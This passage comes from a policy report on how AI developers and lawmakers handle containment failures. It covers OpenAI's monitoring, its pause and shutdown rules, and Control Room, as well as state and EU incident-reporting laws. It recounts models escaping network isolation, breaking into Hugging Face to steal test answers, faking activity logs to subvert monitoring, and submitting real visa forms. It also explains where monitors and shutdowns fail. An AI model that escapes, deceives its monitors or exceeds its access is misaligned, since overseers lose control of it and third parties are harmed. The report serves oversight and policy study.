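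Second, OpenAI extended its monitoring. Detectors flag suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity, and automated investigators then examine the model's actions and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). These monitors had not been running on the evaluations that led to the breach. OpenAI now required them for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that gave tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

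OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes extra compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Inference is the computing a model does to produce its output. If half of a research group's inference were monitored, monitoring would add about 10% to the group's total inference compute. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not say what share of its computing it monitors, so outsiders can't work out how much extra compute it uses in total.

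This kind of monitoring also depends on models revealing what they are doing. Fortune cites research, including work at Anthropic, showing that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real goals. OpenAI said it had designed its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions.

The third part was the 30-minute pause rule. Staff have 30 minutes after an alert to rule out a violation, and OpenAI aims to issue that alert within 30 minutes after its monitors detect concerning activity. A model could therefore keep running for an hour after detection without anyone breaking the rule.

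### September 20

On September 20, a research model in training got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI called the incident less severe than the earlier ones. It was a near miss and the first real test OpenAI has disclosed of the August rules.

The alert worked well. According to OpenAI's account, as reported by Chinese state television in 吴's *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person responded three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown had failed.

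If this was a highest-priority alert, staff missed the 30-minute limit by about two hours. Someone picked up the alert almost at once, so the delay was in stopping the run, and more sensitive monitors would not have shortened it.

A drill in which staff had to halt a live run might have exposed the problem, because it would have tested the alert, the people and the shutdown mechanism together. In 2025 OpenAI gave safety drills a lower priority in its framework, saying it preferred to test its safeguards continuously. Continuous testing can include the shutdown mechanism, but it often focuses on whether an attacker can get past the safeguards.

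Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, concludes that the August improvements were insufficient. This is clearly true of the isolation, since OpenAI had set out to ensure that a single compromise would not open a path to the internet, yet one gap was enough. OpenAI then blocked the route at two independent layers, which suggests that it had lacked that kind of backup there. The principle may have been right but not yet fully implemented, because in August the company had said only that it had started to implement its stronger requirements.

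The monitoring has a better record. In the summer, agents had been inside Hugging Face's systems for about eight days before OpenAI's alert, while in September the alert came within minutes. Without the August changes, staff might have learned of the escape much later or not at all.

OpenAI was already monitoring many of its most important training runs before August, and this one might have been among them, so it is hard to be sure. But agents had also reached the internet during training in May, without leading to an effective response. The August changes at least required monitoring for such runs and connected it to people who could act.

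A successful alert also doesn't show whether the monitors missed other escapes. Kahn reports that Transluce, an independent AI research group, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. OpenAI had not responded to questions about this.

### Testing a safeguard on the incident that produced it

Before September, the best evidence OpenAI had offered for its new monitoring came from running its monitors on records of the July incident. It found that the system it had since deployed would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That would probably have been early enough even with September's two-and-a-half-hour delay. OpenAI also concluded in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident.

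These results show that OpenAI had the means to detect the breach and had not used them. They are much weaker evidence that it would detect the next incident, because during its investigation OpenAI had used hindsight to make its monitors better at finding the kinds of behavior that occurred in July. If the deployed system included those improvements, it was tested on the same kinds of behavior it had been improved to detect.

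Suppose there is an even chance that a monitor is broad, catching 90% of new kinds of incident, or narrow, catching only 20%. Its designers have adjusted it until it catches the July incident, so it passes the replay either way, and the chance that it is broad stays at 50% however many times the replay is run. If it then catches one incident of a new kind, that chance rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%.

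This calculation assumes that people would have learned of the new incident even if the monitor had missed it. That is true in a planned test, because the testers know what they did. In real use, missed incidents often stay hidden, so September's alert is better evidence than the replay but weaker evidence than a planned test.

A replay has two other weaknesses. The recorded models cannot react to being stopped, whereas in July the real ones found another way out soon after staff closed the first. A replay of one incident also doesn't measure false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every action would pass, even though staff would soon learn to ignore it.

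OpenAI was right to build tests from the long-running model's failures, since the tests can catch the same fault if it returns in a later model. But they have a similar limit, because passing them could not show that the long-running model had no undiscovered faults. OpenAI acknowledged in July that test conditions will never perfectly match real use.

### The second pause

OpenAI announced the second pause on September 25, along with its report on the escape. The company stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, although the public versions of ChatGPT kept running. The August rules required pausing only the activity that raised the alert, so managers again went further than they had to. The wider pause also gave protection in case other runs had the same gap.

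The pause had a clearer reset condition than the 30-minute rule. According to Kahn, OpenAI said that training would stay paused until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more red-teaming (deliberately attacking its own defenses). Confirming the fix guards against a repeat, and red-teaming is a way to find weaknesses that the incident did not reveal. OpenAI gave the Associated Press a vaguer condition, saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It also expected to pause again in future.

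OpenAI will not restart the affected run, according to the Beijing newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). It plans to begin a new one with more measures to keep the model on task. The model escaped even though the old run's reward system already penalized this kind of escape, which is a reason not to rely on training alone to prevent another.

OpenAI's accounts of when work resumed are hard to reconcile. EconoTimes reports that the company later said the pause lasted from September 20 to October 1. But KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI announced on October 23 that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. OpenAI may have restarted different kinds of work at different times.

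The main evidence for restarting came from red-teaming. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes using the company's strongest models to attack the new defenses. The models found ways to escape isolated machines, reach the internet and communicate between supposedly separate tasks. Because these failures were new, they were a better test than replaying what happened in July. However, even after these models stop finding gaps, a more capable model, or the same models with more computing power, might find others.

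OpenAI was also considering a stricter condition for future runs. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on September 28 during the pause, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would become a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind that nuclear and aviation companies use. Staff would then need a positive reason to continue, even if no alert had sounded. OpenAI described safety cases as an aspiration and published only initial guidelines.

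### What had changed by November

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes safeguards for research, employee use and public release. OpenAI reviews each model and its safeguards at the end of one stage and decides whether the model can go on to the next. Readers can compare these safeguards with the August rules using EconoTimes' summary.

| Safeguard | August rule | What happened on September 20 | November measure |
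|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Several barriers between models and the internet | One gap was enough | Training without live internet access, with models searching for gaps |
| Monitoring | Required for training and evaluations with tools, above a set capability | Alert within 15 minutes | Covers all activity by the most capable research models |
| Stopping | Staff expected to pause within 30 minutes if they cannot rule out a violation | Automatic shutdown failed; run continued for about two and a half hours | Automatic pause if a model reaches the internet; output stops within 35 seconds of an order to halt |

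The new stopping system, Control Room, also cuts off the output of these research models if Control Room itself becomes unavailable. This corrects the September weakness more thoroughly than a repaired off switch would, because a broken system now stops the models by default. An ordinary technical fault could sometimes halt valuable research, but that is a minor problem compared with being unable to stop an escaped model. The 35 seconds start when someone or something gives the order to stop, so they do not include the time needed to notice a problem.

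Training without live internet access also does more than close the September gap. Like the steel enclosure around the Boeing 787's batteries, it limits the damage from faults that nobody has identified. OpenAI does not claim that its environments are impossible to breach.

The automatic pause is narrower. It takes effect when a research model reaches the internet, as happened in both the July and September incidents. A model could tamper with its tests or secretly communicate with other agents without going online, and stopping it could still depend on monitors and staff.

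The trigger is also of little use once a model leaves the research stage, because employees can then give it access to the internet and company systems. Before then, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. The long-running model passed the tests that existed at the time but misbehaved during internal use, and OpenAI discovered the problem only because it was still monitoring the model.

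## AI incident laws: which events count and what they set off

OpenAI wrote its own alert and shutdown rules and can change them, but lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have adopted incident rules that no developer can change on its own. Certain events trigger these rules, which mostly require the developer to report the event to the government. Officials then decide whether anything else should happen.

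### California: four kinds of incident

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four events:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
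4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

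Only the fourth event can be a near miss. A developer would not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if nobody was physically hurt, although the thief could misuse the copy for years. The same law's whistleblower protections use a slightly wider definition, which also counts theft of the weights if it leads to property damage.

The developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. This shorter deadline seems designed to prevent harm, but it applies only to events that already meet the definition of an incident, so a dangerous near miss outside the four categories has no reporting deadline.

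The report needs to contain only the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The office must review the report and may pass it to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. From January 1, 2027, the office must also give the legislature and the governor a yearly summary without company names. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says the reports' consequences are unclear. The law does not require the state to investigate after a report or the developer to reassess the model.

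Another part of SB 53 comes closer to an automatic rule. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a developer's framework promised a pause after any containment failure, California could penalize the developer for not pausing. But the developer could delete the promise, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. In the earlier model of commitment, the law raises *r*, the penalty for breaking a promise, but does not raise the penalty for withdrawing one.

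California's Department of Technology must reconsider certain definitions each year, but "critical safety incident" is not among them, so the yearly review won't necessarily fix that definition.

### New York: the same definition with a shorter deadline

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that New York, California and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically.

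New York has a different deadline. According to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guidance, a developer there has 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Because of the second condition, a developer can't delay the deadline by putting off its conclusion. New York's penalties are also higher, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. From 2028, the state office that receives the reports must produce a yearly report recommending any changes to the law, which could include a wider definition of an incident. The legislature would have to pass these changes.

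New York's original bill, published by the New York State Senate, was much closer to a near-miss rule. A "safety incident" only had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", and the first kind of incident the bill listed was a model acting autonomously. In 2026 the legislature rewrote the act and adopted California's narrower term.

Another New York bill would have the office review its regulations every year and update them "where the office deems necessary" to reflect, among other things, critical safety incidents. This resembles a rule that tightens automatically, but officials could consider the incidents and leave the regulations unchanged.

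### Serious incidents in Europe

The EU's AI Act has separate reporting duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants (Article 73), and for the most capable general-purpose models (Article 55), as the European Commission (2025) explains in draft guidance. Under Article 55, developers of these models must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

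The Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other incident that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition also requires harm, but it has no minimum of 50 victims or $1 billion.

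The details are in a code of practice that developers can sign to show that they comply, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. Once a developer learns that its model was involved in an incident, the code gives it two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The developer must then send updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The reports must cover the chain of events, the root cause and the corrective actions.

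The code also mentions near misses in its rules on Model Reports. Before releasing a model, a signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable. Under the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. The chapter lists near misses involving that model or a similar one as an example of such grounds.

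Under the EU code, a near miss is a reason to update a model's risk report. But the update isn't automatic, because the developer decides whether its explanation still holds. The code's reference to similar models is valuable because an escape at one company can be a reason for another to reassess its own models. California and New York require less after a near miss, even one that meets their definition.

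An industry submission on a draft of the code proposed removing near-miss reporting. The final code's reporting deadlines apply only to serious incidents, so a signatory could update its Model Report after a near miss without filing an incident report.

| | California | New York | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses that developers must report | Deception of the developer that shows increased catastrophic risk | Same as California | None as such |
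| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| What starts the deadline | Discovering the incident | A reasonable belief that it occurred | Learning of the model's involvement |
| What must follow | Review by a state office | Review by a state office | Root-cause analysis, corrective action and regular updates |
| What officials may do | Pass the report on | Pass the report on | Demand information or access, or order a recall |

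### One breach, two answers

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to steal test answers, nobody was hurt and the known damage was far below $1 billion. Under SB 53, the breach could therefore be reportable only as deception of the developer.

Arnold and Llerena went through this part of the definition in July. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but public accounts didn't yet show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The exception for evaluations probably didn't apply, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest requirement to meet was that the deception demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.

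At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later said that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident, which is a fair description of the law. But later in August, outside investigators reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks very much like using deception to subvert monitoring.

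SB 53 names a cyberattack without human oversight as one of three routes to catastrophe, so an AI system that carries one out against its developer's wishes is at least some evidence that catastrophic risk is higher than people thought. But stealing test answers is far less serious than killing 50 people. Reasonable lawyers could disagree, and the law doesn't require a developer to report when in doubt. OpenAI's 30-minute rule handles uncertainty better because it favors a pause in unclear cases.

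Arnold and Llerena identify a more basic problem. The government needs incident reports to find out whether a model deceived its developer and how dangerous it is, but California requires a report only if the developer has already concluded that both conditions are met.

OpenAI notified European authorities about the breach, GovAI reports. This is unsurprising, because the code lists serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, as a separate category with no minimum number of deaths. The models were still in testing, but that was not an obvious reason to skip reporting, since the code's duties apply throughout a model's life, including before release, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. On July 20, OpenAI's investigators linked its agents to the attack, so the five-day deadline would have ended on July 25 if the breach was serious enough.

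OpenAI may not have been legally obliged to make the notification. Lawyers can argue over what makes a breach "serious", and a cautious company would probably notify anyway. The Commission also could not yet enforce these rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2, 2026, as the date when the Commission could start demanding information, access to models or recalls.

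Neither set of rules required anyone outside OpenAI to investigate. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation, but that was his own decision. The outside investigators had access only because OpenAI invited them, and they agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked. GovAI adds that the EU rules don't require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

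The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that, since the breach, OpenAI has been asking for a stronger SB 53. The company had opposed SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach.

### Twenty visa applications

A smaller incident fell outside all these definitions. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on October 9, 2026, disclosed that Claude had, among other things, submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have. Anthropic didn't name the organizations involved but said some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies.

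*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that a model in testing submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August through the State Department's public website. The department processed none of them, and an official said its systems had not been hacked. Philadelphia police also received a false tip about a homicide from an Anthropic model.

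Cross (2026) says in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that the applications were incomplete and that Anthropic's practice environments had failed to load. If so, the weakness was that the model could continue on a real website when its practice website was unavailable. Ending the test would have been safer. OpenAI's newer stopping system does something similar, cutting off a model when the stopping system itself fails.

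This was a near miss with little potential for disaster, and Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal. SB 53 would not have required a report, because the model submitted the false forms to the State Department, while the law covers deception of the developer. The EU code's category for cyberattacks doesn't fit well either, since the model used a form anyone could fill in.

The federal government responded with a demand that had no such definition. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump had announced five days earlier, declared that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," it said. Curi and colleagues point out that the statement included no enforcement method or penalties.

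The demand also didn't define "incident". Anthropic's disclosure included cases in which Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. A company that had to report every such workaround immediately might send the government many trivial reports, while a less cooperative company could decide that no workarounds counted. The task force also told companies to adopt safeguards to ensure that "these failures do not reoccur". A company could comply by blocking its models from visa forms, without investigating why a model in a test could reach a live website.

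Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, and reporting deadlines normally start at discovery, so no deadline could have revealed the May application in May. Anthropic contacted the State Department on October 8, which would have missed New York's 72-hour limit if that law had been in force and had covered the event. But most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew, so better monitoring would have shortened it more than a stricter deadline.

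### Proposals for a better trigger

GovAI's policy brief, published in September, makes seven recommendations:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to tell which developer's agent did something.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
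6. Try out safe harbors, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would have brought the Hugging Face breach clearly within the law. The third would add an automatic response, similar to the investigation that US banking law requires after a costly bank failure. The banking trigger is a dollar amount, but someone would still have to define a "sufficiently serious" near miss. If a regulator decided case by case, the response would no longer be automatic.

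The seventh is the most useful for correcting an underlying weakness, because the fix would depend on what the investigation found instead of being set in advance. But it would bind only the developer that had the incident. Other developers would learn about the weakness but wouldn't have to act on it, and officials would still have to decide to tighten the rules for everyone.

Arnold and Llerena also want regulators to require reports about near misses, unexpected behavior and security failures, and to have the power to adjust the list as they learn. They suggest requiring short, easy reports for a wide range of events and more demanding disclosures for a narrower range. This is a good way to deal with false alarms, which do little harm if they only trigger a one-page form. They also want officials to have investigative powers, since a short report leaves out most of what matters, such as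 how hard the test environment was to escape and whether the developer had ignored earlier warnings.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues are concerned with rules under which no one escalates an incident until harm is confirmed. The Hugging Face breach only partly fits their three conditions for acting earlier. No single party had the whole picture, since Hugging Face could see an intruder but did not know whose agents were responsible, while OpenAI had the agents' records but had not connected them to the intrusion. The window for intervention was also short. But the third condition, that severe, irreversible harm is likely, was doubtfully met, so even this early-escalation rule might not have covered the breach. It seems better suited to deciding when to declare an emergency than to collecting reports of near misses.

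Ordinary reporting rules would be easier to apply if they were triggered by an observable event rather than by deception or catastrophic risk. A law could require a short report whenever a model used an outside computer system without its developer's permission. This would cover the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's September escape and probably the visa applications, and staff could usually establish the facts from logs. It would miss a model that deceived its developer without leaving the company's own systems, so it should supplement the existing definition.

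### Three bills in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

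Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act has the strictest default, since an advanced model would stay unreleased unless officials approved it. But the trigger is a planned release, so the approval requirement would not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, which took place during internal testing.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Blocking a model would require a decision by officials, and an incident would not automatically tighten any standard.

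The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see near misses without waiting for a report. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but someone would have to decide to use that power. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start. Developers would also be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This rule is more automatic, because a company in Hugging Face's position could seek compensation without waiting for a regulator. Liability does little about a near miss that leaves no victim, such as an escape that staff stop in time.

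### Should a near miss cost money?

The revised FRONTIER Act reportedly includes penalties for near misses. The argument for them is that the same carelessness can lead to a near miss or a disaster, depending only on luck. If developers are penalized only after a disaster, they may reasonably expect to get away with poor containment for years. Penalizing each escape gives them a reason to improve it before anyone is hurt.

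The argument against penalizing near misses is that the developer often knows about one before anyone else does, and a penalty may encourage it to keep quiet as well as to be careful.

Suppose that a near miss carries a fine *F*, that hiding it carries an additional fine *G*, and that the government discovers a hidden near miss with probability *q*. Reporting costs the company *F* for certain. Silence costs *q*(*F* + *G*) on average. The company therefore saves money by reporting only if

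*F* < *G* × *q* / (1 − *q*).

Suppose *G*, the penalty for hiding a near miss, is $1 million, California's maximum, and the government would discover one hidden near miss in ten. A company would then save money on average by staying silent whenever *F*, the fine for the near miss itself, is above about $111,000. If *F* is also $1 million, reporting costs $1 million and silence costs $200,000 on average. The company would still have some reason to prevent near misses, but only a fifth as much as if it paid the fine every time, and the government would learn nothing from nine out of ten. To make reporting worthwhile, *G* would have to exceed $9 million, three times New York's maximum for a repeat violation.

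Real companies also care about publicity, which can make either choice less attractive. Fines of this size matter little to a large frontier developer, because its yearly revenue is by definition above $500 million and $1 million is less than 0.2% of that.

The chance of discovery, *q*, matters more than the exact fines. Hugging Face detected the attack and announced it before OpenAI had identified its own agents, so OpenAI would have had trouble keeping the breach secret. Penalties are less likely to suppress reports of events that outsiders can detect like this. An escape that ends inside the company's own network may have no outside witnesses, so a penalty could discourage reporting much more. GovAI's recommendations on identifying agents and preserving data would help by raising *q*.

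Companies can also respond by looking less carefully for near misses, since one that nobody discovers starts no deadline and leads to no fine. Arnold and Llerena describe the same problem with risk assessments. If a company has to disclose only what its assessment finds, it has a reason to do a weaker assessment or none at all. They recommend setting minimum requirements for assessments and letting companies combine reports without naming the company involved in each case. The second idea protects the companies that look hardest, but makes it harder for the public to see which company has the most incidents.

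### Safe harbors and their limits

A safe harbor removes *F* for companies that report promptly while keeping the penalty for concealment. In the example, a company would then pay nothing for reporting but would still pay $200,000 on average for staying silent. Aviation's protection for pilots who report their own mistakes works similarly.

One objection to shielding companies from fines for incidents they report is that it lets careless companies off. A developer could leave a known gap in its network, report each escape through it, and never be fined. The law can limit this by withdrawing protection if the developer fails to fix a fault it has already reported, so that it could be fined for a second escape through the same gap but not for an escape through a new one. This would also help enforce GovAI's proposed follow-up on repairs.

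A pilot who reports a mistake was also endangered by it and usually gains little from having made it, but an AI company may have saved money or time by leaving out the safeguard that failed. This is a good reason to protect the company's report but not everything it describes. Officials could agree not to fine a company for a near miss it disclosed, but still order repairs, investigate further, or act on evidence they found elsewhere. The agreement also shouldn't prevent victims from seeking compensation.

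Wei and Heim compare incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries and distinguish systems run by regulators from systems run by agencies without regulatory powers. A company may be more open with an agency that can't punish it. But such an agency can't order repairs either, and it may have to keep details from the regulator that can. SB 53 already keeps incident reports out of California's public records, so adding immunity could leave outsiders unable to tell whether the state is protecting honest reporting or protecting companies from criticism.

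GovAI recommends a pilot, which is sensible because nobody knows how many near misses developers don't report. Embedded evaluators could record near misses independently and check what share of them the company reported. This could help show whether a rise in reports came from more honest reporting or from more danger.
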